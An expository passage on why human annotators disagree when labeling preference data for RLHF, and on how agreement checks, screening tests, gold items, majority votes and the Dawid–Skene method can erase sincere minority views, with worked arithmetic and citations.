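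Developers deliberately use AI labels for some purposes, and OpenAI could buy a chatbot's judgement directly. But when annotators secretly consult a chatbot, the dataset records its preference as a human one. Hidden use also undermines the independence that makes it worthwhile to ask several people. Suppose three annotators judge each item, and each has a 10% chance of consulting the same chatbot. At least two of them will consult it on about 3% of items, and the chatbot will then decide the majority verdict. If the chance is 30%, this happens on 22% of items.

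The usual quality checks could make such labels look better than honest ones. A chatbot doesn't get tired and may well answer a repeated question more consistently than the participants who changed their minds after three days. Language models' answers also tend to agree with one another, as they did in Dsouza and Kovatchev's tests. Agreement might therefore be unusually high in a project where many annotators secretly rely on chatbots.

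## Why annotators disagree

Developers often check preference labels by giving the same responses to several annotators and counting how often they agree. The check is popular because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether annotators disagree because they made mistakes, have different tastes or hold different values.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, compared two filters meant to stop a company chatbot from answering controversial questions. They treated the filters as two annotators and ran both on 7,795 questions from PRISM.

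| | Second filter: not controversial | Second filter: controversial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter: not controversial | 6,720 | 988 | 7,708 |
| First filter: controversial | 23 | 64 | 87 |
| Total | 6,743 | 1,052 | 7,795 |

The filters gave the same label to 6,784 questions, or 87%. But the first filter called 98.9% of the questions uncontroversial and the second 86.5%. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed 85.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, p_o, with this chance agreement, p_e:

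κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.870 − 0.857) / (1 − 0.857) ≈ 0.09

The kappa is low because the first filter flagged only 64 of the 1,052 questions that the second flagged. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it can be used when different people label different items, as they normally do in microtasks.

If annotators choose between two responses and pick the first as often as the second, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. With four responses, chance agreement is 25%, and 60% raw agreement gives about the same kappa.

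Early RLHF projects measured agreement between different groups of people and over different numbers of options. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's paper on its 2022 assistant, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. In an earlier project, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), researchers agreed with one another on about 60% of four-way comparisons and with paid labelers on 38% or 46%, depending on the task.

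### What a split vote can mean

A 70–30 split over the two lunch-break responses can come from firm disagreement, shared uncertainty, or indifference. In each case, two annotators picked at random will disagree 42% of the time.

| What annotators think | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% always prefer the short message and 30% the longer reply | 42% | 0% | 0% |
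| Everyone wavers and picks the short message seven times in ten | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer the short message, and 60% don't care and pick at random | 42% | 30% | 60% |

In the last case, nobody prefers the longer reply, even though it gets 30% of the votes.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can separate such cases, however many labels a developer collects. The labels reveal only the overall balance between the responses. To measure lasting disagreement between people, the developer must ask some annotators twice. In the notation of the proof, lasting disagreement τ is the variance between people in their average answer, where a vote for one response counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. It follows that

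τ = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement of one person with themselves)

For the three rows of the table, τ is 0.84, 0 and 0.24. Repeats alone don't show how many people are indifferent, so the developer also has to offer a "no preference" option.

The proof assumes that annotators don't remember their first answer when they are asked again, and that those with no preference are equally likely to choose either response. An annotator who picks the longer response whenever they are indifferent would look, on a retest, like someone who firmly prefers long responses. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that lasting disagreement may not be about values, because τ includes stable differences in how annotators read the guidelines.

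The number of labels needed is another obstacle. The simulations used 512 anonymous labels for each question, plus up to 64 repeated judgements and 64 labels with the extra option. Real pairs typically get one to five labels, so a developer could estimate τ for a category such as medical advice, but not for one pair of responses. The check would still be useful, because wavering is common. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts they rated.

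### Ten reasons for disagreement

Another approach is to read the disputed responses and look for what might have divided the annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for two datasets. In MultiPref, 189 people recruited online compared about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four people judged each pair and could call it a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response for helpfulness, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores. They restored the divergent ratings that NVIDIA had dropped, which brought the total to about 12,000 pairs.

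The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators favoured different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least two annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, calculated in the same form that NVIDIA used. NVIDIA's much higher figure came from filtered data and measured agreement on the score of one response rather than on which of two was better.

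The measured kappa values suggest that annotators differed by more than an occasional slip. Slips alone could produce this many diverging pairs, because a single dissenter makes a pair count as diverging. If every annotator shared the same view but one label in ten went against it, 34% of pairs with four annotators and 27% of pairs with three would show a conflict. But kappa would then be about 0.64, well above the measured values. The comparison is rough because the real data include ties and degrees of preference.

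To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted what they found into four classes with ten causes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
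| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% because one pair can have several causes. A typical dispute over length involved two answers to whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one 356 words long and the other 53. An underspecified prompt told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other showed a command line and waited for input. One safety dispute involved a question about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, which one response answered and the other rejected. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's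 harmlessness data, which probably explains why refusals caused far more disagreement there than in HelpSteer2.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) goes a little further, citing the study as evidence that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of the disagreements. The table doesn't quite support this. Its "errors" class covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may overlook or consider more or less serious. It has no class for annotators who clicked the wrong button or didn't read the text, because such slips can't be seen in the responses.

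The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement without asking the annotators, and people who look for a reason can usually find one. Most pairs of responses differ in length, including pairs on which everybody agrees, so a difference in length doesn't prove that it caused the dispute. When three of the researchers independently coded another 50 pairs from each dataset, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With samples this small, the shares could easily be off by ten percentage points. The study makes a good case that sensible people could disagree about many of these pairs, but it doesn't show how many annotators had a sensible reason.

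### How much of this concerns values

Style is the largest class in both datasets. Refusals, which most obviously involve values, play a part in 20% to 45% of the disputed MultiPref pairs, depending on how much the causes overlap, and in at most 8% of the disputed HelpSteer2 pairs. Someone who prefers a 53-word answer about necklaces to a 356-word one is hardly expressing a moral conviction, and a user who gets the longer answer can ask for a shorter one. If style disagreements involved nothing more than this, developers could handle many disagreements by letting users choose their own settings.

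But style and content often change together. In the lunch-break example, only the longer reply mentions legal rights. If most annotators prefer short messages, the reward model may learn to favour responses that leave those rights out, even though nobody voted against mentioning them. Technical level also affects who can understand the answer.

People seem to agree about the importance of some model qualities much more than others. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100 before chatting with any model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16. Alignment with the participant's own values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so people disagree even about how much their values should matter. But these ratings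 correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for choosing a response, so a survey of principles can't replace judgements of actual responses.

### Background and culture

PRISM participants chose their own topics and scored the responses without guidelines on what makes a good one. The researchers asked them to have some conversations about personal values or controversial subjects, to bring out disagreements that ordinary requests might not.

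When Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models by participants' scores, the order changed with where participants lived. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among participants in the United States, another fell seven places in Asia and a third rose seven places in Africa. These regional shifts are weaker evidence of cultural difference than they look, because random samples of 100 participants also produced quite different rankings. The order also changed with the topic. The model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

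People from different backgrounds also ask about different things, which could explain some of the gaps. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants anywhere else. The researchers therefore looked for groups of people who had asked essentially the same question, such as the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Individuals within these groups still gave different scores, so the choice of topic does not explain all the differences.

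The researchers also tested what happens when only some people choose the model that everyone gets. When 100 American men chose, other Americans tended to be less satisfied than when a representative sample chose. When 100 white participants chose, average satisfaction across the whole population was slightly higher, but non-white participants were less satisfied. American participants favoured even the most popular model over the three others shown with it at most 45% of the time. Differences in values are one reason, but random variation in scoring would also keep any model from winning every time. The participants were English-speaking online workers, disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the range of opinion worldwide is probably wider.

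Meta's Community Alignment project made values easier to see by controlling the responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses. For most prompts, the researchers prepared one balanced response and two that leaned in opposite directions, either between traditional and secular values or between security and self-expression. The fourth was a language model's ordinary response.

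In all five countries, most people's choices put them near the middle, but substantial numbers favoured each combination of values. Nationality is therefore a poor guide to what an individual wants, and adding annotators from more countries does not by itself capture the range of opinion within each country. The survey can't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the responses to bring them out.

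Ordinary preference data may hide these conflicts because the responses are too similar. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expression values and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. A set of four independently generated responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. If all four responses offer secular comfort, an annotator who would have wanted a mention of faith has to choose on other grounds, perhaps length. This may partly explain why style is so prominent in the disagreements that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied, though nobody has tested this on their data.

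Prompting one model for four responses representing diverse values helped. At least one of the four was traditional 60% of the time. The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 annotators made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, so in those cases researchers don't have to guess from the responses alone why two people disagreed.

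### What forced choice hides

An annotator who picks one response may think the other is terrible or almost as good. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tried to tell these cases apart in Malaysia, a country with several large ethnic, religious and language groups. Their opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

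In the study, 20 Malaysians judged AI responses to 107 prompts that were based on local online discussions of subjects such as language, religion and work. Three randomly assigned participants marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not and gave a reason. For 85 prompts (79%), more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three participants. A system that keeps only the most popular response would discard the other acceptable ones.

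The participants' overall acceptance rate is enough to explain the 79%, so the figure does not show that they agreed about which responses were acceptable. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If every judgement had been an independent random draw with that probability, a response would have had a 72% chance of getting at least two approvals, and about 80% of prompts would have had more than one such response.

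The individual judgements are better evidence against forced choice. In 225 of 321 cases (70%), one participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. Their reasons suggest that at least some did so thoughtfully. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three judges accepted practical advice, and two also accepted a response that weighed moral principle against career obligations. If those two had been forced to choose one response and had chosen differently, the dataset would have shown a conflict, even though both accepted both responses.

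In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), pairs of annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a response was acceptable and 72% of the time on which of two was better. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since annotators can easily agree on acceptability if most responses are acceptable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) recommends letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable when the instructions leave room for interpretation. Such labels preserve some of the information a forced choice loses, but they don't show when a person accepts two responses and strongly prefers one.

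Three judges per prompt are also too few to establish what a community accepts. If 40% of the relevant public would accept a response, a majority of a random panel of three will accept it 35% of the time. If one person in ten holds a particular view, a panel of three will include nobody who holds it 73% of the time, compared with 35% for a panel of ten. Chua and colleagues note that a question about one region may have gone to three people from elsewhere. Their final sample was small and uneven, with nine Chinese and five Malay participants, so it can't show what Malaysians in general think.

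### The case that disagreement is mostly error

Some disagreement appears to be error, since it varies with labelers' skill and the difficulty of the task. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers' agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if some labels were mistakes. But the researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so better-trained labelers would not have removed all the disagreement.

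Some recent evidence also fits this view. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether chatbots support people's control over their own decisions, 468 online workers assessed 900 responses, with about five workers assessing each one. OpenAI's o3 model matched the workers' average score better than individual workers matched the average of the others, with an alpha of 0.58 against 0.32. When the researchers reviewed cases where the model and the workers disagreed, they usually agreed with the model, perhaps because the workers lacked knowledge or time. However, a judge with middling opinions can match an average more easily. A worker with a sincere minority view would match it poorly even if they made no mistakes.

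The error view is strongest where someone can check the answer. Anthropic had not expected its crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and in 2022 they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A second annotator who clicked on such a link would be right to disagree, because whether it works is not a matter of perspective. The same goes for arithmetic, quotations and whether a response keeps to a word limit.

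Kraus and Kroll place labeling tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, where disagreement means someone made a mistake. Recognizing what a photograph shows is in the middle, because clear instructions settle most cases but some images are ambiguous. At the other end are tasks such as identifying sexist language, where annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Forcing agreement on these can make the labels worse. In one project they describe, researchers worked hard to get consistent ratings of television violence and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

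Annotators make some plain mistakes even on subjective tasks, so a developer can't simply keep every dissenting label. Xu and colleagues distinguish legitimate variation from errors, where the annotator had no valid reason for the label. They argue that preserving the variation is worthwhile in itself, even if it doesn't improve the model, but acknowledge that the two are still hard to tell apart in practice.

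A single comparison can also mix questions that have a right answer with questions of taste and values. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.0% when they judged only helpfulness and 66.5% when they judged only safety. Some of the disagreement probably came from how they weighed helpfulness against safety. In medical advice, the dose is either correct or not, but how bluntly to describe the risks depends partly on taste and values. If annotators give only an overall preference, one who misses a wrong dose and one who prefers a gentler tone can give the same label.

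## How screening and majority votes remove minority views

When labels conflict, most developers use agreement to decide which ones to trust. They hire people who agree with the researchers, drop those who often disagree with their colleagues, and give each item the label that most annotators chose. These steps remove mistakes, but they also remove honest minority views. Annotators who hold such views can still be outvoted even if they pass the hiring test.

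### Hiring tests

OpenAI screened the contractors for InstructGPT in four ways, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It measured how often applicants agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank responses. It also graded their answers to delicate prompts and asked for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The last question partly made up for OpenAI being legally unable to hire contractors by demographic group. The 75% agreement thresholds were soft, and the researchers used their judgement to make the final choice.

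Meta set a stricter test for Llama 2, its 2023 open model. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that applicants graded and ranked answers in 31 questions and passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26, so an applicant who disagreed on five would fail. In another test, applicants had to match the team's criteria on 80% of the answers, some of which were on sensitive topics. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, notes that these tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Meta did not publish the number of annotators or their demographics.

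Tests like these catch people who read carelessly or misunderstand the guidelines. They can also exclude people with honest views, and how many depends on the questions. When OpenAI's researchers compared summaries for an earlier project, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If Meta's 31 questions had been as contentious as those comparisons, a member of its own team would have had only about a 5% chance of passing. Meta therefore probably chose clearer questions, at least for that test. Questions on sensitive topics are more likely to exclude honest views, because an applicant can understand the guidelines perfectly and still disagree about what is acceptable.

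Such screening tests suit annotators who act, in Coyne's terms, as an extension of the designers. If the developer wants to know what people think, nobody can correct for the test's effect later, because rejected applicants provide no labels.

### Test items with known answers

Once people are at work, developers check them with gold items, which are tasks the developers already have answers to. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), from an early OpenAI project, describes how Scale AI made them. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers and kept the items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items, unmarked, into the work of freelancers and filtered out those who did badly on them.

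Gold items are good at catching people who click at random or have misunderstood the task. Trusted labelers will often disagree about a contested item and so keep it out of the test, which should protect honest dissenters, but a small group can agree by chance. If 70% of people prefer response A and 30% prefer B, three trusted labelers drawn from the same population will be unanimous 37% of the time, and in 93% of those cases they will favour A. A freelancer who sincerely prefers B is then marked wrong. Five trusted labelers would be unanimous 17% of the time. The risk is higher if the trusted labelers resemble one another more than they resemble the freelancers.

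OpenAI's need to check its annotators also influenced what it asked them to do. An earlier version of the project used ratings from 1 to 10, which can contain more information than a choice of the best response. But two good annotators often used the scale differently, and when most scores were 7s and 8s, an annotator could get past the filter with a simple strategy. The final version asked for the best of four responses, partly because that made it easier to tell good annotators from bad ones.

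Some projects retrain annotators who fail screening. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), 14 people labeled the sentiment of comments on Bangladesh's July Uprising. Each had to reach a kappa of at least 0.65 in a qualification round, and 2% of the later items were gold items, which have predetermined answers. Anyone who fell below the threshold had to stop, retrain on the relevant ambiguous cases and qualify again. Retraining may suppress minority opinions even when the annotators who held them stay, since someone who has learned the expected answer to an ambiguous political comment has good reason to give it. When two annotators disagreed, a senior validator decided, but the project kept both original labels so other researchers can see what the validator overruled.

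### Removing annotators and disputed items

Developers also look for annotators whose labels differ too much from everyone else's. This works well if someone can check the suspect labels. In *Auto-Features* (2026), annotators matched phrases in car adverts to a list of features. The researchers compared the labels from 44 annotator accounts with a language model's labels and, where possible, with other annotators' labels. Their preregistered rule, which required poor agreement with both, flagged no accounts. They then removed two accounts based only on poor agreement with the model. A manual review of all 30 records from these accounts confirmed that the task had been misread. For example, the word "Alarm" had been linked to a power socket.

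The researchers replaced the 30 records with the model's own labels, and overall agreement between people and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693. Some of this rise was inevitable because the new labels match the model perfectly. The manual review is a better justification for the removal, but it was possible only because the errors were obvious, such as labelling an advert for a car alarm as being about a power socket. A reviewer can't check a consistent preference for short answers in this way, yet NVIDIA's vendor removed HelpSteer2 annotators for consistent disagreement. Such rules can change results. In the PluriHarms simulation, keeping only the more consistent annotators flipped about a tenth of the harm verdicts.

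NVIDIA also removed disputed ratings and whole items. Three people rated each HelpSteer2 response, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings were over two points apart on the five-point scale. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most. If these still differed by more than two points, it dropped the prompt and both responses, which removed about 10% of the samples. Together, all the checks excluded about half of the annotations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may have come from individual preferences, and say they chose the two-point limit to balance reducing noise against losing data. Zhang and colleagues note that the original HelpSteer2 release left out the samples with high disagreement. Anyone who used it to study disagreement would have underestimated how much people differ.

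NVIDIA applied much the same rule to its next dataset, which has over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 people. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.89 and attribute it partly to the filtering. If three of five annotators prefer the short lunch-break message and two prefer the longer reply, the rule keeps only the three matching labels, so a 60–40 split appears unanimous in the dataset. If there were only two possible answers, at least three of any five labels would match, so the rule would produce perfect agreement even if annotators answered at random. NVIDIA's six-point scale weakens this effect, but the 0.89 still measures agreement only among the labels the filter kept.

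NVIDIA also removes a comparison from the HelpSteer3 data if even one annotator says that neither response is valid, so the model never learns from that objection that both responses are bad. If the remaining scores average out to a tie, the comparison stays in the public dataset, but NVIDIA does not train its reward models on it. The researchers say that a large disagreement suggests either that the task was "overly subjective" or that annotators missed something. If the aim is to learn people's values, only the second is a good reason to discard labels.

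Researchers outside preference work use similar filters. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) had people rate the quality of explanations and removed every explanation whose ratings had a standard deviation above 1.25. It also removed participants who gave every explanation the same score, usually a 3. Most of these participants had probably stopped paying attention, but this filter would also have removed someone who honestly found all the explanations mediocre.

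### What a majority vote does to a 30% view

If several labels for an item remain, the developer often keeps only the most common one. The arithmetic that makes this vote effective against random slips also applies when the minority labels are sincere. Suppose 30% of the pool firmly hold view B and three of them, drawn at random, judge an item. B wins if two or three of the panel hold it:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

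With five annotators, B wins 16.3% of the items. If the developer keeps every label, B keeps its 30%.

| Share of the pool holding B | B's share if all labels stay | Items B wins, panels of three | Items B wins, panels of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

Majority votes reduce the views of small minorities the most. A view held by one person in ten loses almost three quarters of its share with panels of three and over 90% with panels of five. Adding more annotators per item, the usual remedy for noise, makes the loss worse.

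The calculation assumes that annotators report their view without error, that the developer draws them independently from a large pool, and that B's share is the same for every item. Real pools depart from these assumptions. For instance, if most people who hold B work in one language, B may win the majority vote on items in that language and lose nearly everywhere else.

Splitting the work among many panels has the advantage that the outcome doesn't depend on a single draw of annotators. If the same three people judged every item, B would have a 21.6% chance of winning every item and a 78.4% chance of winning none. With a new panel for each item, B would still win 21.6% of items on average. But a developer who takes the majority vote before fitting a reward model still passes on a more lopsided split than the annotators gave, and the winning label is the same whether the vote was 3–0 or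 2–1.

### Why the Dawid–Skene method can make it worse

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each person is without any gold items. *DAiSEE* (2016), a video dataset that used the method to combine labels of people's boredom and engagement, sets out the steps:

1. Estimate the most likely true label of every item from all the labels it received.
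2. Compare each annotator's labels with these estimates to get that annotator's error rates.
3. Estimate the true labels again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule applies, such as a maximum number of rounds.

For step 3, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formula

P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × Π θ_m(z_m | k)

where π_k is the estimated share of items with true label k, z_m is the label that annotator m gave, and θ_m(z_m | k) is the estimated probability that this annotator gives that label when the truth is k. The product runs over everyone who labeled the item. If annotators are counting how often a name occurs in a document, this is an excellent idea, because the careful counters will usually agree with one another and the method will learn to trust them.

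However, the method infers reliability from agreement with other annotators, without comparing labels with anything outside the dataset. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls this "a popularity contest for labels". When a question has no single true answer, people who consistently hold the less popular view look inaccurate.

Suppose all annotators agree on 60% of the items and split 70–30 between answers A and B on the other 40%. Three randomly chosen annotators judge each item, and nobody makes a mistake. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each annotator a single accuracy figure and treat both answers as equally likely at the start.

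The first round uses the majority vote as its estimate of the truth. On contested items, a person who holds B matches the majority only when at least one other panel member also holds B, which happens 51% of the time. A person who holds A matches it 91% of the time. When undisputed items are included, estimated accuracy is 80.4% for people who hold B and 96.4% for people who hold A.

Now take an item where two people who hold B outvoted one who holds A. With the new weights, the odds that A is the true label are

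(0.964/0.036) × (0.196/0.804)² ≈ 1.6

so the method overturns the vote and changes the label to A. It does the same to every other item with this split. In the next round, the estimated accuracy of those who hold B falls to 64%, while the others reach 100%. B now wins only if all three panel members hold it, which happens on 2.7% of contested items, compared with 21.6% under a simple majority vote.

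The estimates can then affect who stays on the project. According to *CROWDLAB* (2022), people conventionally use the method to score annotators by how often they match the estimated truth. A developer who dismissed everyone below 70% would lose everyone who holds B, though none of them had made an error. A later method, GLAD, also estimates each item's difficulty, so a wrong answer to a hard question counts less against an annotator. But it still treats a contested question as a hard one with a single right answer.

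Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, found the same problem in simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels for each of 500 items. As they increased the number of items on which the two groups disagreed, majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three related methods became less accurate about the minority's views but remained accurate about the majority's.

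### Whose labels lose the vote

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent the people who voted. They calculated the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority's in eight tasks: recognizing hate speech, positive or negative sentiment, and six emotions. For joy, the majority label represented most annotators about equally well. Kappa was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 annotators in the disgust task and for over 450 of the 1,481 in the sentiment task. Some of these annotators may have been careless, and kappa can be low because a label is rare, so these figures don't show how many sincere views the vote removed.

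The sentiment data also included the annotators' backgrounds. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority label and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The difference is small compared with the variation within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.27), so an annotator's race is a weak predictor of how often the majority will overrule them. The p-value of 0.03 may also be unreliable, because the reported test implies about 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators in the dataset. Differences by gender and politics were not significant.

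These results are weaker than some summaries of the field suggest. Which views are in the majority depends on whom the company hired. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, concludes that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, white and male perspective, which may be true of many datasets. But in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), women, white people, graduates and members of Generation Z each made up a majority of the annotators. The researchers modeled the rules each group seemed to use to judge whether content was safe. Most groups had rules that marked as unsafe some content that the overall majority had labeled safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn these objections.

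A majority vote can also hide disagreement about where one label ends and another begins. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts that three crowdworkers each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed about nearly half of the posts. On 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

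The researchers take this to mean that disagreement is concentrated at the boundary between hate speech and offensive posts. The figure is high for one of four possible kinds of dispute, but most disputes still involved someone who found the post normal. They also found that workers disagreed on 68% of the posts labeled offensive, compared with 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal posts. This is partly because offensive is the middle category, which people can confuse with the categories on either side.

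They then trained three versions of a small language model to classify the posts.

| Training labels | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hateful or offensive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Share of votes for each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Each annotator's own labels, predictions averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

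The test counts the majority label as correct, so if one of three voters could easily have voted differently, even a perfect model would often miss it. The drop of 22 points or more therefore doesn't by itself show that the models fail minorities. The confidence scores are more informative. When the model trained on majority votes was wrong about a boundary post, it was 71% confident on average, because its training labels didn't record any disagreement.

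Muhumuza and colleagues also looked for signs that the disputes came from misreading. Annotators had highlighted the words behind their choice, and the highlights overlapped about as much between pairs who chose different labels as between pairs who agreed (0.59 and 0.57, where 1 means identical). This suggests that many had noticed the same words and judged them differently, though some may have clicked the wrong label by mistake. The researchers acknowledge that with only three annotators per post they can't separate different thresholds from noise, since a 2–1 split may mean that one person misread the post. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) used only items with at least four labels for the same reason.

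### The case for screening

People who want to preserve disagreement still need to remove careless work, because random clicks look like disagreement. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a study of disagreement, had five Americans judge whether each tweet was offensive and used tweets labeled by three expert linguists to filter out spam. The researchers considered this filtering crucial, even though some tweets ended up with fewer than five labels and had to be dropped.

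Keeping every label can also make a model worse at predicting what groups of people think. Ivey and colleagues trained models on real ratings of politeness and compared their predictions with how each demographic group had voted on new items. Models trained on majority votes did better than a model trained on all the individual labels. In this case, majority voting evidently helped more by removing noise than it hurt by removing minority views.

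Developers can also screen annotators without penalising disagreement. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two actions by an AI agent that might leak private information, and explained each choice in writing. A language model flagged vague explanations, and the researchers reviewed annotators with many flags before removing any. An annotator with an unusual opinion and a specific reason would pass. The method takes more time per label, and it may disadvantage people who judge well but write poorly.

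### Keeping individual labels

A developer can train a model to predict each annotator's answer instead of a single majority answer. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) describes an earlier study by Davani and colleagues in which such a model did as well as or better than models trained on majority votes. The results on HateXplain were less encouraging. The version with separate predictions for 106 annotators was less confident in its errors, but its accuracy on disputed offensive posts fell from 45% to 25%. Muhumuza and colleagues point out that a likely reason is their averaging of the 106 predictions at the end, which may have removed the minority views again.

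Jury learning replaces that average with the developer's explicit choice of who should decide. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how individual annotators would rate the toxicity of online comments from 0 to 4. The developer specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. It also shows each juror's predicted rating.

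The model's predictions of individuals' ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives everyone the same prediction. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only people's demographic groups was off by 0.81, so more than two thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. A developer who recorded demographics but not who gave which label would therefore lose most of the benefit.

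The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. The share of non-white members in the 16 juries they analysed was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. That difference reflects both the juries and the use of a different model, and it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37% on the rest.

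These gains required more than half a million labels, five for each of 107,620 comments, from 17,280 people who had also given their race, gender, politics and other personal details. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose a biased jury, or use the jury to avoid responsibility for a decision. The system will not form a jury if the dataset has too few people from a requested group.

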